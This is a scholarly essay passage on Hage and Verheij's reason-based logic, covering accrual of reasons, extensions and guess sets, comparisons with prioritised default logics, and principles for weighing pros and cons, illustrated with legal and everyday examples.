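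Default logic blocks any default whose conclusion would contradict the facts, a safeguard that reason-based logic lacks. Suppose the facts are that Tweety is a bird and cannot fly. In default logic, the default that birds fly then has no effect on Tweety. In reason-based logic, if the theory contains nothing else about the matter, the rule that birds fly applies, Tweety's being a bird is an unopposed reason to conclude that it can fly, and the theory contradicts itself. Hage and Verheij acknowledge this with an abstract example of the same form. They chose to leave every such conflict to the domain theory, so the drafter would have to exclude the rule for birds known not to fly.

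### When weaker reasons add up

Hage and Verheij's first objection to ranking rules concerns accrual, the combined force of several reasons that point the same way. Suppose Peter is a murderer who had a difficult youth and has never offended before. They want to express that neither mitigating fact is enough to spare him by itself but that the two together are. This takes three weighing statements. Two of them state that murder outweighs a difficult youth alone and that it outweighs a first offence alone. The last states that the two mitigating facts together outweigh the murder:

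`Outweighs({had_difficult_youth(x), first_offender(x)}, {murderer(x)}, ought(punished(x)))`

The last statement has a set of two reasons as its first entry. Hage and Verheij print `&` instead of the comma, which would turn the two facts into a single reason, whereas the rules produce two.

A ranking of single rules cannot show that two reasons together outweigh a third when neither does so alone. To get the right result when only one mitigating fact is present, the rule about murderers must rank above both the rule about difficult youths and the rule about first offenders. It then also prevails when both facts are present, because the ranking has no entry for the two weaker rules together.

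Nair and Horty find the same pattern in a decision about a wedding. The trip is inconvenient, and Max would not make it to see only his aunt Olive or only his aunt Petunia, but he would make it to see both. One could add a fourth reason, seeing both aunts, and rank it above the inconvenience, but Nair and Horty find it implausible that this reason is wholly independent of the reasons to see each aunt, and they know of no successful account of how to derive it from them. Reason-based logic does not derive it either. Instead, the drafter states that the set of the two reasons outweighs the inconvenience.

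In a footnote, Hage and Verheij mention two ways in which their rivals might respond. One is to rank sets of rules, as Brewka and Gordon, in *How to Buy a Porsche* (1994), attempted. Their buyer cares more about a low price than about having a nice car, and more about a low price than about having a fast one, but would pay for a car that is both. Brewka and Gordon write `v` for the value of satisfying a wish and state the buyer's preferences as inequalities:

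- `v(cheap) > v(nice)`
- `v(cheap) > v(fast)`
- `v(nice) + v(fast) > v(cheap)`

The buyer can use any numbers that satisfy these inequalities. The Toyota is cheap but neither nice nor fast, and the Porsche is expensive but nice and fast, so the buyer chooses the Porsche. The difficulty with accrual therefore affects rankings of single rules, but not every logic based on preferences.

Adding values works only if the reasons reinforce each other. In *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (2005), Prakken describes a runner who dislikes both heat and rain but finds the combination less unpleasant than either alone. A sum of positive values cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so Brewka and Gordon's method could not represent this runner by giving heat and rain a positive value each. The 1994 version of reason-based logic can do so easily, because the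 drafter can write one weighing statement for heat, another for rain and a third for both.

The 1996 version works less well for this runner. Verheij lets a conclusion follow when some of the pros outweigh all the cons, on the assumption that further pros can only help. Suppose that rain alone is a stronger reason to stay at home than two days without exercise are to go running, but that rain and heat together are a weaker one. On a hot, rainy day, the statement about rain alone still implies that the runner should stay at home, while the statement about both implies that she should go, so the theory contradicts itself. Prakken proposes that when a combination of reasons is available, its members should no longer count separately, which would prevent the contradiction.

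The other response in the footnote is to write a more specific rule for each combination. One rule would punish murderers who are first offenders, another would punish murderers who had a difficult youth, and a third, more specific than both, would spare murderers to whom both facts apply. (The footnote mistakenly reverses these three conclusions.) Hage and Verheij reject this for the same reason they reject listing every flightless species in the rule that birds fly.

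Prakken gives the rivals a better defence, which is that a computer could generate the combined rules automatically and that reason-based logic also needs a separate judgment about the strength of each combination. Ten reasons on one side can form 1,023 non-empty sets, and the drafter may have to compare each set with the opposing reasons unless the theory contains some general principle. The number of rules is therefore not a strong argument against the rivals.

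He sees a greater problem in reasons that turn out to be flawed. Suppose two witnesses, Andy and Bob, give the same testimony, and the theory has one rule for a single witness and another for two witnesses who agree. To avoid counting the testimony twice, the two-witness rule switches off the single-witness rule. If Bob proves unreliable, an exception to the single-witness rule has no effect, because that rule is already off, and his testimony still counts under the two-witness rule. The drafter has to repeat the exception in every rule for a combination of witnesses that could include him. In reason-based logic, an exclusion that names Bob removes his testimony before any weighing, leaving only Andy's. People also argue in this order, asking first whether each witness is reliable and then how much the reliable ones prove together.

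Collecting reasons one by one can also give the wrong result. In an example from Nair and Horty, two symptoms each suggest a different disease treated with the same drug, but together they suggest a third disease for which the drug is unsuitable. With a rule for each symptom, reason-based logic would yield two reasons to give the drug and none against, so by A6 the patient would receive it. To prevent this, the drafter has to know about the third disease and add a rule that excludes the other two rules when both symptoms occur.

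### The order of steps

Hage and Verheij's other objection concerns logics that compare whole arguments without regard to the order of their steps. Suppose Peter had a motive and an opportunity to commit a murder, but he also has an alibi, and he grew up poor. The theory contains six rules, ranked here from strongest to weakest:

1. A murderer ought to be punished.
2. Someone with an alibi is not the murderer.
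3. Someone with a motive and an opportunity is the murderer.
4. Someone who had a difficult youth need not be punished.
5. Someone who grew up poor had a difficult youth.
6. Someone who is not a murderer need not be punished.

The argument for punishment uses the rules about motive and murder. One argument against it uses the rules about alibis and innocence, and another uses the rules about poverty and difficult youths. If each argument is only as strong as its lowest-ranked rule, the argument for punishment is the strongest, because the rule about motive ranks above the rules about poverty and innocence. It follows that Peter ought to be punished, even though the rule about alibis ranks above the rule about motive, so he should not count as the murderer at all.

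In reason-based logic, the reasoner has to settle whether Peter is the murderer before she can use the rule about punishing murderers. A weighing statement that the alibi outweighs motive and opportunity leads to the conclusion that he is not. The rule's condition is then not met, and no reason to punish him remains. Hage and Verheij also rank the rule about innocence above the rule about murderers, which is the opposite of the order they list, but the derivation does not need this ranking.

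The rivals' best reply is that they need not compare whole arguments. Hage and Verheij acknowledge in footnotes that their example depends on one way of handling preferences, and that Pollock, Prakken and others had proposed comparisons that respect the structure of arguments. Brewka's prioritised default logic also proceeds in steps. *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reasoner repeatedly picks the strongest default whose condition she has already established, unless its conclusion would produce a contradiction. In Peter's case she cannot begin with the rule about murderers, because nothing yet establishes that he is one, so she begins with the alibi and concludes that he is not the murderer. This blocks the rule about motive, so the rule about murderers never applies and Peter is not punished.

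This method has difficulties when a strong rule depends on a weak one. Pardo and colleagues discuss a fitness enthusiast who was born in Scotland. The rules, from weakest to strongest, are that people born in Scotland are Scottish, that fitness enthusiasts dislike whisky, and that Scots like whisky. In prioritised default logic, the reasoner applies the fitness rule first, because she has not yet established that the man is Scottish. By the time she has, she already accepts that he dislikes whisky, so the strongest rule has no effect.

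In reason-based logic, the conclusion that he is Scottish follows because nothing opposes it. The reasoner weighs his being Scottish against his love of fitness only after drawing that conclusion. If the weighing statement matches the ranking of the rules, she concludes that he likes whisky.

Not all prioritised default logics work in Brewka's way. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) describes a version by Rintanen in which the highest-ranked default always takes effect if it does so in at least one possible set of conclusions. In this version the Scot likes whisky, but Peter is in trouble again. There is a possible set of conclusions in which he is the murderer and ought to be punished, and since the rule about murderers ranks highest, that set prevails despite his alibi. The four methods give four different combinations of answers:

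| Method | Peter, who has an alibi | The Scottish fitness enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole arguments by their weakest rule | Ought to be punished | Dislikes whisky |
| Brewka's prioritised default logic | Need not be punished | Dislikes whisky |
| Rintanen's version | Ought to be punished | Likes whisky |
| Reason-based logic, with matching weighing statements | Need not be punished | Likes whisky |

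Everyone should want the alibi to protect Peter, but the right answer about the Scot is disputed. Pardo and colleagues cite Prakken and Sartor for the view that in legal reasoning an argument is as strong as its last rule, so the argument for whisky wins. They also cite researchers who prefer to judge an argument by its weakest rule when dealing with inconsistent information. On that view, a strong rule about Scots should not make up for doubt about whether the man is Scottish.

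A weakness of reason-based logic is that a conclusion based on poor evidence counts as much as any other once it has been derived. If the benefits office works out the length of the woman's journey from an old timetable, the journey weighs as much as if someone had timed it. The drafter can correct this only by adding a rule about the evidence. For example, the rule could make an outdated timetable a reason to conclude that pay and similarity outweigh the journey, just as Mary's suitability was a reason to give less weight to Richard's papers.

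## What is the weighing relative to, and what fails as a result?

Under R5, the benefits office must weigh all the derivable reasons for and against calling the job suitable. Under R2, it may use a rule only if its theory does not imply that the rule is excluded. Both steps require the office to know everything that follows from its theory while it is still working out what follows.

### Why "all derivable reasons" is circular

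In predicate logic, a reasoner can add conclusions one at a time, because a conclusion that follows now will still follow after she has drawn others. The office cannot do this, because its conclusion depends on which reasons it has weighed. Suppose it has found two reasons, pay with similarity and the journey, and has used its weighing statement to conclude that the job is suitable. It then finds from its remaining premises that the job involves night shifts, which would harm this woman's health. This is another reason against suitability, and the office did not include it in the weighing.

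The office cannot solve this by postponing all weighing until it has found every reason, because it can find some reasons only after weighing something else. If two doctors disagree about the night shifts, the office has to weigh their opinions before it knows whether her health is a reason against the job.

Hage and Verheij avoid this problem with a method from Reiter's default logic. The reasoner first assumes that a set of sentences S, the guess set, is a complete list of what follows from the theory. She then derives conclusions step by step, consulting S whenever a step depends on something not following from the theory or on having all the reasons. Since S stays fixed, nothing she derives later can undermine an earlier step. If her final set of conclusions is the same as S, the guess was right.

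### The operator Γ

For a given theory T, the 1994 version defines Γ(S) as the smallest set of sentences that meets the following conditions:

- Γ(S) contains T and everything that follows by predicate logic from members of Γ(S).
- If Γ(S) contains the validity of a rule and facts that meet its condition, and S does not contain the rule's exclusion, then Γ(S) contains the rule's applicability.
- R3 and R4 hold within Γ(S), so an applicable rule yields a reason to apply it, and a rule that applies yields a reason for or against its conclusion.
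- Take all the reasons for and against a sentence that S contains. If Γ(S) contains a statement that the pros outweigh the cons, it also contains the sentence. If it contains a statement that the cons outweigh the pros, it also contains the sentence's negation.
- Γ(S) contains every statement that a non-empty set of reasons outweighs the empty set, and every statement that a rule is not excluded if it is applicable.

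An extension of T is a guess set E for which E = Γ(E). This means that the guess contains nothing unsupported (E ⊆ Γ(E)) and leaves out nothing that has support (Γ(E) ⊆ E). A sentence is derivable from T if and only if it belongs to every extension of T.

In the example of Peter's punishment, the first guess is empty. Γ(∅) contains the sentences that the rule is applicable and that Peter's theft is a reason to apply it. It doesn't contain the sentence that the rule applies, because the empty guess contains no reasons to weigh. The next guess is Γ(∅), which contains the reason to apply the rule, so the second round adds that the rule applies and that the theft is a reason to punish Peter. The third round adds that Peter ought to be punished. The fourth adds nothing, so the result of the third round is an extension. Hage and Verheij note that it is the theory's only extension.

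Feeding each result back in as the next guess works in Peter's case, but with some theories the results never settle.

### Why deduction cannot reach "it will rain"

The 1996 version starts from truth instead of derivation. Verheij first describes how facts about rules and reasons depend on each other. For example, if a valid rule's condition holds, the rule is either excluded or applicable. A conclusion follows deductively if it is true in all circumstances where the premises are true. He adds that one could write a complete set of deduction rules for this relation, as logicians have done for predicate logic.

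However, such deduction is too weak even for the couple planning their picnic. Suppose their theory has only two premises:

`Weather_report(rainy_day)`
`Valid(rule(weather_report(weather_type), weather_type))`

The premises do not imply that it will rain. Both can be true when the forecast is bad at predicting local weather, which excludes the rule. If the rule is not excluded, there may still be a reason against applying it. If it applies, there may be a reason against expecting rain, such as a cloudless sky. The couple can deduce only that at least one of four things is true: it will rain, the rule is excluded, there is a reason against applying the rule, or there is a reason against expecting rain. To conclude that it will rain, they have to assume that the other three are false. Peter's punishment likewise depended on the rule not being excluded and on there being no reason against applying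 it or against punishing him.

Verheij adds two rules of inference for this purpose. In his version, a reason against a sentence is simply a reason for its opposite.

- **EXCLUSION\*:** Suppose it follows from T relative to S that a rule is valid and that a fact meets its condition. Then it also follows that the rule is applicable on the basis of that fact, unless S contains `Excluded` for this rule, fact and conclusion.
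- **WEIGHING\*:** Suppose it follows from T relative to S that pro₁, …, proₙ are reasons for a conclusion, that con₁, …, conₘ are reasons against it, and that the set of these pros outweighs the set of these cons. Then the conclusion also follows, unless S contains a reason against it other than con₁, …, conₘ.

These rules and ordinary deduction determine what follows from T relative to S. An extension is again a guess set that equals its own set of consequences. The couple's theory has an extension with no exclusion, no reason against applying the rule and no reason against rain. In that extension, it will rain.

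As long as S stays fixed, adding premises to T can only add conclusions. Someone who withdraws a conclusion after learning something new does so because the old guess no longer matches the theory. The Argentine logician Carlos Alchourrón, who rejected non-monotonic logics on philosophical grounds, proposed something similar. According to Maranhão's *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?*, he connected implicit assumptions to the premises and revised those assumptions instead of changing the notion of consequence. Maranhão points out that this procedure also generates non-monotonic logics, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. A reader of a reason record might still prefer it, because a list of assumptions shows what the office took for granted.

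### One theory in both versions

The two versions treat new reasons differently. In both, the office's weighing statement that pay and similarity outweigh the journey leads to the conclusion that the job is suitable. Suppose the office then learns another fact about the job, which a valid rule in its theory makes a reason, but does not add another weighing statement.

| What the office learns | 1994 version | 1996 version |
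|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Suitable | Suitable |
| The contract is permanent (a new pro) | No conclusion | Suitable |
| The work would harm her health (a new con) | No conclusion | No conclusion |

In the 1994 version, the weighing statement must list exactly the reasons for and against the conclusion that are in the extension. If the permanent contract is also a reason for suitability, the statement no longer matches, and the office can't conclude that the job is suitable even though the added reason supports that conclusion. WEIGHING\* lets the office ignore the additional reason for suitability, but a reason against suitability that the weighing statement does not list still blocks the inference.

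Removing a con can also leave the office without a conclusion. Suppose the only weighing statement is that pay and similarity outweigh the journey and the health risk together. A medical report then clears the woman for night work, so only the journey counts against the job. The 1994 version gives no conclusion because the set of cons no longer matches the one in the statement. The 1996 version gives none either, because every con listed in the statement must itself follow, and the health risk no longer does. The case for suitability is now stronger, but neither version lets the office conclude that the job is suitable without a further premise.

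Hage and Verheij offer two optional rules that a drafter can add to the 1994 version. Under one rule, if a set of reasons outweighs another, this is a reason to hold that any larger set containing the first set also outweighs the second. Under the other rule, it is a reason to hold that the first set outweighs any subset of the second. These rules would restore the office's conclusion after the news about the contract and after the medical report. Because they only give reasons, they allow exceptions for cases like the runner in the heat and rain, while WEIGHING\* does not.

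Matching sets also causes a minor technical problem. In both versions, `{a, b}` and `{b, a}` are different names for the same set, so a program that compares names would find no match. A few axioms stating that order does not matter would fix this. Both versions mention these axioms but don't give them in full.

### When the office leaves out a reason

Suppose the theory contains the woman's health problem and a valid rule that makes it a reason against suitability, but the office's guess set omits this reason. Relative to that guess, the job is suitable. But because the theory contains both the fact and the rule, it also follows, relative to that guess, that her health is a reason against the job. The consequences therefore contain a sentence that the guess lacks, so the guess is not an extension. The office cannot hide the omission by guessing that the health rule is excluded, because nothing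 in the theory supports that exclusion.

If nobody entered the health problem in the theory, the comparison does not reveal it, because the guess matches its consequences. The job is suitable relative to the premises. The logic can therefore expose a reason that the office's premises imply and its record omits, but not a fact that the office failed to collect.

### When sentences support each other

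Hage and Verheij define Γ(S) as the smallest set that meets the conditions, which is meant to exclude sentences supported only by each other. The 1994 definition does not quite achieve this. Suppose Anna and Ben vouch for each other, and nobody else has vouched for either of them. One rule makes Anna's reliability a reason to think Ben reliable, and another makes Ben's reliability a reason to think Anna reliable.

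This theory has one extension in which neither Anna nor Ben counts as reliable, as one would expect, and another in which both do. If the guess S contains a reason to think Anna reliable and a reason to think Ben reliable, the condition on weighing puts both conclusions into Γ(S), and these conclusions then generate the reasons that S contained. This circularity arises because the condition takes its reasons from S without requiring that Γ(S) contain them too.

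A derivable sentence must belong to every extension, so nobody can derive that Anna is reliable. But the loop can still block other conclusions. Suppose a third rule excludes the rule about theft if Anna is reliable, perhaps because she testified that the theft happened too long ago. In the second extension, the rule about theft is then excluded and Peter's punishment does not follow, so his punishment is no longer derivable, although there is no independent ground for believing Anna. WEIGHING\* prevents this by requiring that the listed reasons follow from the theory.

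### Theories with no extension

Suppose the head of the benefits office issues a circular suspending all circulars. In the notation of 1994, this is a valid rule whose condition always holds and whose conclusion is its own exclusion:

`Valid(rule(1, true, excluded(rule(1))))`

If a guess contains the rule's exclusion, the rule is not applicable, so the guess contains a conclusion that nothing supports. If the guess does not contain the exclusion, the rule is applicable and nothing counts against applying it, so the exclusion follows and the guess is missing it. No guess is right, so the theory has no extension.

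Under the 1994 definition, a sentence is derivable if no extension lacks it, so when there are no extensions, every sentence is derivable. The office could derive both that the job is suitable and that it isn't, even if the only fault were in a circular about stationery. Hage and Verheij call this result counterintuitive. A program could avoid it by treating the absence of an extension as an error in the theory and deriving nothing until someone corrects the error.

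A theory also has no extension when a rule contradicts a fact, as in the case of Tweety, the bird that cannot fly, even if no rule in the theory refers to itself. Hage and Verheij describe the general case, in which P and Q are both true and a valid rule leads from P to not-Q. The truth of Q is not itself a reason for Q, so nothing opposes the rule. A guess that does not exclude the rule therefore leads to a contradiction, which by predicate logic implies every sentence, including that the rule is excluded. A guess that does exclude the rule blocks it, so there is no contradiction to support the exclusion, and this guess fails too.

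### Theories with several extensions

Suppose two insurance policies cover the same loss, and each contains a clause that excludes its own cover if the other insurer pays. In one extension, the first insurer pays and the second policy's rule is excluded. In the other, the reverse holds. The policyholder can derive that one of the two insurers pays, because that is true in both extensions, but not which one.

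Hage and Verheij choose this sceptical approach because they think a sentence found in some extensions but not others would have only a circular derivation. Their example is two rules that exclude each other unconditionally. A record of a credulous reasoner's decision would have to state which extension she had picked, since nothing in the theory favoured it.

Accounts of both versions of the logic attribute the lack of an extension, or the existence of more than one, to self-reference, which is possible because sentences can refer to other sentences. Verheij compares this to the paradoxes of self-reference. But two extensions can also arise when no rule mentions another rule. Suppose Ann and Ben apply for one job. Ann's degree is a reason to hire her, Ben's experience is a reason to hire him, and hiring either is a reason not to hire the other. If the guess is that the employer hires Ann,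 there is a reason against hiring Ben and no weighing statement to overcome it, so it follows only that Ann is hired. The guess that the employer hires Ben works equally well, so the theory leaves the choice open without being paradoxical.

The drafter can remove the second extension by making Ben's experience a reason against hiring Ann, and Ann's degree a reason against hiring Ben. The theory then has one extension, in which no appointment follows until someone adds weighing statements about the degree and the experience. The supermarket case took this form.

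Hage and Verheij hold that the drafter of a theory, not the logic, should prevent such problems. To do this, the drafter needs a way to recognise a troublesome theory in advance, and neither version provides one. Verheij returned to the subject in a later logic, DefLog. *DEFLOG* has a section on the extension existence problem and the extension multiplicity problem.

### Checking that something does not follow

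Hage and Verheij admitted in 1994 that they were not fully satisfied with their definition of extensions. They found it unintuitive. It is also not constructive, since it can be used to test a proposed set of conclusions but gives no procedure for building the set from the premises.

In general, no program can carry out even this test. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a sentence follows from given premises in predicate logic. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the sentence follows, but it may go on forever if the sentence does not, and no general method can distinguish a search that will never end from one that needs more time. Reason-based logic requires knowing that certain sentences do not follow, because one has to know that the exclusion of the rule about theft does not follow before using the rule, and that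 no further reason follows before weighing the reasons.

A simple premise can start an endless search. Suppose a rule is excluded if the rule that authorises it is excluded, and the theory has a term for the authorising rule of any rule. To find out whether the rule about theft is excluded, a program checks whether its authorising rule is excluded, then that rule's authorising rule, and so on. A person can see that this search will never produce an answer, and a programmer could make the program stop in this case. But Church and Turing's result implies that no set of such safeguards covers every case.

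The office can avoid the problem by keeping its theory finite. It draws up a fixed list of people, facts and rules and treats the list as complete, so every statement about "all" jobs or rules becomes a finite list of particular statements. It also has to limit how deeply sentences can refer to other sentences, because otherwise it could form infinitely many sentences about the exclusion of rules about exclusion. A program can then determine in finite time whether any given sentence follows from the theory.

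The program can find all the extensions by trying every guess about which exclusions and reasons are in S, since no other members of S affect the result. The number of guesses doubles with each possible exclusion or reason, so twenty of them require 1,048,576 guesses.

If the theory is also non-circular, nobody has to guess, because the questions can be ordered so that each answer depends only on earlier ones. For example, the rule about punishment has an exception for old offences, which itself has an exception for war crimes. A program first settles whether the offence was a war crime, then whether the exception for old offences applies, and then whether the rule about punishment does. By the time the program relies on something not following, it has already worked through everything that could have implied it. If no conclusion contradicts a fact or another conclusion, this procedure produces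 the theory's only extension. The example of the two insurance policies is circular because each insurer's liability depends on the other's. Ann's and Ben's appointments depend on each other in the same way.

The logic that Hage, Verheij and Lodder presented in 1993 did not use guesses. Like the version with Pat the shoplifter, it strictly required the reasoner to settle first whether each relevant rule is applicable. This requirement helps when a rule makes itself inapplicable. To settle whether the rule is applicable, the reasoner would already have to know whether it is, so the question stays open. She can derive nothing from the rule, but questions that don't depend on it are unaffected. In the 1994 version, one such rule makes every sentence derivable.

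### Reasons that someone has put forward

Courts base their decisions on what the parties present and do not search for everything that follows from the law and the facts. One could therefore argue that a decision needs justification only relative to the reasons put forward. An exclusion that nobody has raised would then have no effect, and nobody would have to prove that it cannot be derived.

Hage, Verheij and Lodder sketched a version of the logic along these lines in 1993, as a dialogue between two parties. They thought a dialogue could better handle the burden of proof and cases where a valid argument may not count, such as when the police obtained the evidence illegally. A party who claims something has to defend it if the other party questions it. Each party has a commitment store, a list of what he has claimed or accepted and not withdrawn. Before a party may claim that a rule applies,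 both must have committed themselves to the rule and to the facts that meet its condition. The other party must then accept the rule's conclusion or argue that the rule should not apply, rather than merely question the claim. If he argues against applying the rule, he bears the burden of proof.

In their example, Bert claims that Ernie should go to prison for fifteen years. Ernie accepts that he shot the deputy on purpose, and also the rule about such killings once Bert names the section of the Dutch penal code. When Bert claims that the rule applies, Ernie answers that he killed the deputy to defend the sheriff, whom the deputy was threatening, and that another section exempts people who do this from punishment. Bert looks up the section and withdraws his claim. Bert never had to show that there was no exception. If Ernie had raised none, the rule would have applied.

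In *Hard cases*, Hage, Leenes and Lodder oppose the view that the truth of a legal conclusion depends only on the premises, whatever argument led to it. Hage's later work fits the same approach. He treats defeat in law as the defeat of a justification, and he distinguishes absolute from relative justification. The office was justified in calling the job suitable relative to pay, similarity and the journey. If the woman then produces a medical report, the office is no longer justified relative to the larger set of reasons, but this does not show that its first derivation contained a mistake.

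The 1993 dialogue cannot yet replace the guess set, because Hage, Verheij and Lodder left arguments about weight for later. Their rules can bring out the reasons on both sides but cannot settle a conflict between them. However, one could apply WEIGHING\* to the parties' commitments, treating them as the theory. That theory would be finite and usually small, so a program could check what does not follow from it.

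Their rules also treat the burden of proof too simply. Ernie has to defend his claim of self-defence just as Bert has to defend his claims. In English criminal law, the accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it. To represent this, the dialogue would need separate burdens for raising an issue and for proving it.

A more serious difficulty is that the parties may not know the same things. Suppose the office knows about the woman's health, and its file contains the employer's job description, which mentions the night shifts. If she has never seen the file, she cannot put the night shifts forward as a reason. The decision is then justified relative to the reasons she and the office put forward, although the office's own premises imply a reason against it. Comparing the guess set with its consequences would expose this omission.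 If only the woman's doctor knows about her health, the comparison would not reveal the reason, which will come up only if somebody asks the doctor.

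## Must weighing follow general principles, or may weights vary with context?

In the 1994 version of reason-based logic, the office's statement that pay and similarity outweigh the journey does not cover a job that also comes with a permanent contract. The drafter may write any weighing statement for this new set of reasons, even one under which the permanent contract makes the job unsuitable. A general principle of weighing might rule this out, but such a principle may not hold if the weight of a reason can change with the circumstances.

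### From a list of reasons to a verdict

In *Reason-Based Detachment* (2023), Knoks and van der Torre study weighing without committing to a particular logic. They represent a reason as a fact, an issue that the fact bears on, and a sign (+ for a pro, − for a con). A context is a finite set of reasons together with one issue. A balancing operation gives each context exactly one verdict: + if the reasons favour the issue, − if they oppose it, and 0 if they do neither.

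They formulate twelve principles that such operations may or may not satisfy, including these four:

- **Unanimity:** If all the reasons bearing on the issue are pros, the verdict is +. If they are all cons, it is −.
- **Neutrality:** If all the pros and cons change places, the verdict reverses.
- **Polarity Monotony:** Adding a pro does not change a verdict of +, and adding a con does not change a verdict of −.
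- **Polarity Cut:** Removing a con does not change a verdict of +, and removing a pro does not change a verdict of −.

Suppose the office has separate rules for similar work, higher pay and a permanent contract, so that a certain job has three pros. The only con is that night shifts would harm the applicant's health, and this con is stronger than any single pro. Four of the operations that Knoks and van der Torre define give three different verdicts:

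| Operation | When a side prevails | Verdict on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Counting | It has more reasons than the other side | + |
| All or Nothing | It has reasons and the other side has none | 0 |
| Most Reasons | It has at least four times as many reasons as the other side | 0 |
| Decisive Reason | One of its reasons is stronger than every opposing reason | − |

Knoks and van der Torre admit that counting reasons is too crude for most practical purposes. Still, all four operations satisfy Unanimity, Polarity Monotony and Polarity Cut. An office could therefore follow these principles in every decision and still reach any of the three verdicts about this job. A record that listed only the four reasons and their signs would not show why the office reached one verdict rather than another.

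Neutrality seems to them to be the principle most characteristic of scales. The operation Default Negative violates it by returning a negative result (−) unless the pros outnumber the cons. An office that refuses every evenly balanced application works this way, and so does a court that puts the burden of proof on the claimant.

They also list Neutrality among the principles that Decisive Reason satisfies, but this requires the further assumption that the ranking stays the same when pros and cons are swapped. Suppose the office ranks similar work, which counts for a job, above a long journey, which counts against it. The office may have no ranking for the reverse case, where similar work counts against a job and a long journey counts for it. Decisive Reason then gives + in the original case and 0 in the reversed one, which violates Neutrality.

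In reason-based logic, Unanimity follows from axiom A6, under which any reason outweighs having no reason. Neutrality follows from the form of `Outweighs`, which compares two sets without recording which one contains the pros. The 1994 version guarantees neither Polarity Monotony nor Polarity Cut, but Hage and Verheij's two optional rules make them presumptions. Verheij's WEIGHING\* makes Polarity Monotony strict.

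### Weights as numbers

A follow-up by Knoks, Shao and colleagues, *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* (2024), gives each reason a positive number as its weight in a context. A separate procedure turns these weights into a verdict, and different procedures can turn the same weights into different verdicts. Suppose each of the three pros weighs 2 and the health risk weighs 5. If the procedure adds up each side, the job is suitable by 6 to 5. If it compares only the heaviest reason on each side, the job is unsuitable by 5 to 2. A third procedure, based on a proposal discussed by the philosopher Chris Tucker, requires one side's total to be more than twice the other's, so it gives 0.

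Knoks and colleagues found that almost none of their principles holds if weights may vary freely between contexts. Adding a pro can then reverse a favorable verdict, because the weights of the other reasons may change too. They therefore compare the procedures assuming Fixed Weight, under which each reason has the same weight in every context.

Addition then satisfies Polarity Monotony, but multiplication does not. If a pro of weight 3 outweighs a con of weight 2, adding a second pro of weight 0.5 reduces the product of the pros to 1.5, and the con prevails. Neutrality still fails for every procedure, because the same fact may weigh more as a pro than as a con. Neutrality holds again if each fact must have the same weight on either side.

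Two of their new principles show that a simple principle is not always a good one. Union Monotony requires that if two contexts lead to the same verdict, combining their reasons must lead to it too. Adding up weights violates this principle. If higher pay weighs 3, and a long journey and night shifts weigh 2 each, higher pay outweighs either drawback alone but not both together. Comparing only the heaviest reason on each side satisfies Union Monotony, but only because it ignores accrual, the combined force of several reasons.

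Sensitivity requires any new reason added to an evenly balanced context to tip the balance toward the side it supports. Addition also satisfies this requirement, but the philosopher Ruth Chang would object to it. She holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not precisely equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of careers in law and philosophy. An extra hundred dollars a year for the philosopher would break an exact tie, but it would not normally make philosophy the better choice if the two careers were on a par.

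### Heat, rain and a run

Prakken and Sartor (1998), in *Modelling reasoning with precedents in a formal dialogue game*, introduced an example that seems to refute several of these principles at once. Heat is a reason not to go jogging, and so is rain. But a certain jogger so enjoys the two together that on a hot, rainy day she has reason to go. (The runner in the earlier example only disliked the combination less than heat or rain alone.)

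Suppose we describe the hot, rainy day as a context with two cons and the verdict +. This violates Unanimity, because all the reasons are cons. It violates Polarity Monotony, because heat alone gives − and adding another con changes the verdict to +. It also violates Polarity Cut, because removing the rain changes + to −. Knoks and van der Torre point out these three conflicts and leave open whether to give up the principles or the description. The description also violates their Groundedness principle, which allows a verdict of + only if there is at least one pro. This makes the description look incomplete, since it includes no reason to run.

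The same gap appears in reason-based logic. If one rule makes heat a con and another makes rain a con, it follows by A6 and R5 that she does not run. The drafter cannot correct this by stating that the empty set outweighs heat and rain, because R5 would then yield both conclusions. She first needs a rule under which heat and rain together are a pro:

`Valid(rule(warm_rain, hot & raining, run))`

She can then exclude the two single rules on hot, rainy days:

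`Hot & Raining → Excluded(rule(heat)) & Excluded(rule(rain))`

R2 no longer makes the rules about heat and rain applicable, so the combination is the only reason left, and `Run` follows by A6 and R5. Prakken represents the example similarly in a different logic.

Alternatively, the drafter can leave all three rules in force and add a weighing statement:

`Outweighs({hot & raining}, {hot, raining}, run)`

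There is now one combined reason for running and two single reasons against it. The weighing statement matches these sets exactly, so `Run` follows again. Either way, if the jogger inferred the rain from a wet window and then learns that the moisture came from cooking, the combined reason disappears and she stays at home because of the heat.

The exclusion fits someone who enjoys warm rain, because heat does not count against running on such a day. The weighing statement fits someone who minds both heat and rain but likes having the park to herself, because both still count against the run. If we then learn that she has not run for three days, the exclusion still leaves only pros, so the conclusion stands. Under the 1994 rule, however, the weighing statement no longer matches, and she needs another one.

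Neither repair violates the four principles, because each adds a pro that the original description left out. So whether the example refutes the principles depends on what counts as one reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers reply that heat and rain are not fundamental reasons. They count against a run only because running in them is miserable, so the reason we should weigh is how miserable the run would be.

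Even fundamental reasons do not always add up, because they may overlap. The fact that shooting Vic would cause pain is a reason not to shoot him, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain, but adding the two would count some of the pain twice. An office would make the same mistake if it listed "the journey is long" and "the journey takes three hours" as separate cons. Tucker therefore holds only that fundamental, non-overlapping reasons add up when the options are fully specified and the circumstances that affect the reasons' weight remain fixed. These qualifications make his principle more plausible but harder to test. If some reasons do not seem to add up, a defender can answer that they overlapped, were not fundamental or changed weight with the circumstances. A fair test would have to settle these points before looking at the verdict.

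### Can the same fact weigh more in one case than in another?

Atomism is the view that a fact that is a reason in one context is a reason in every other, with the same direction and weight. Holists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates holism with examples from Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if someone extracted it by force. A person's enjoyment of something is normally a reason to help them do it, but it is a reason not to help if they enjoy humiliating people. A person's need for help is a stronger reason for a passer-by to help if no one else is around, and a weaker one if the person is to blame for the trouble.

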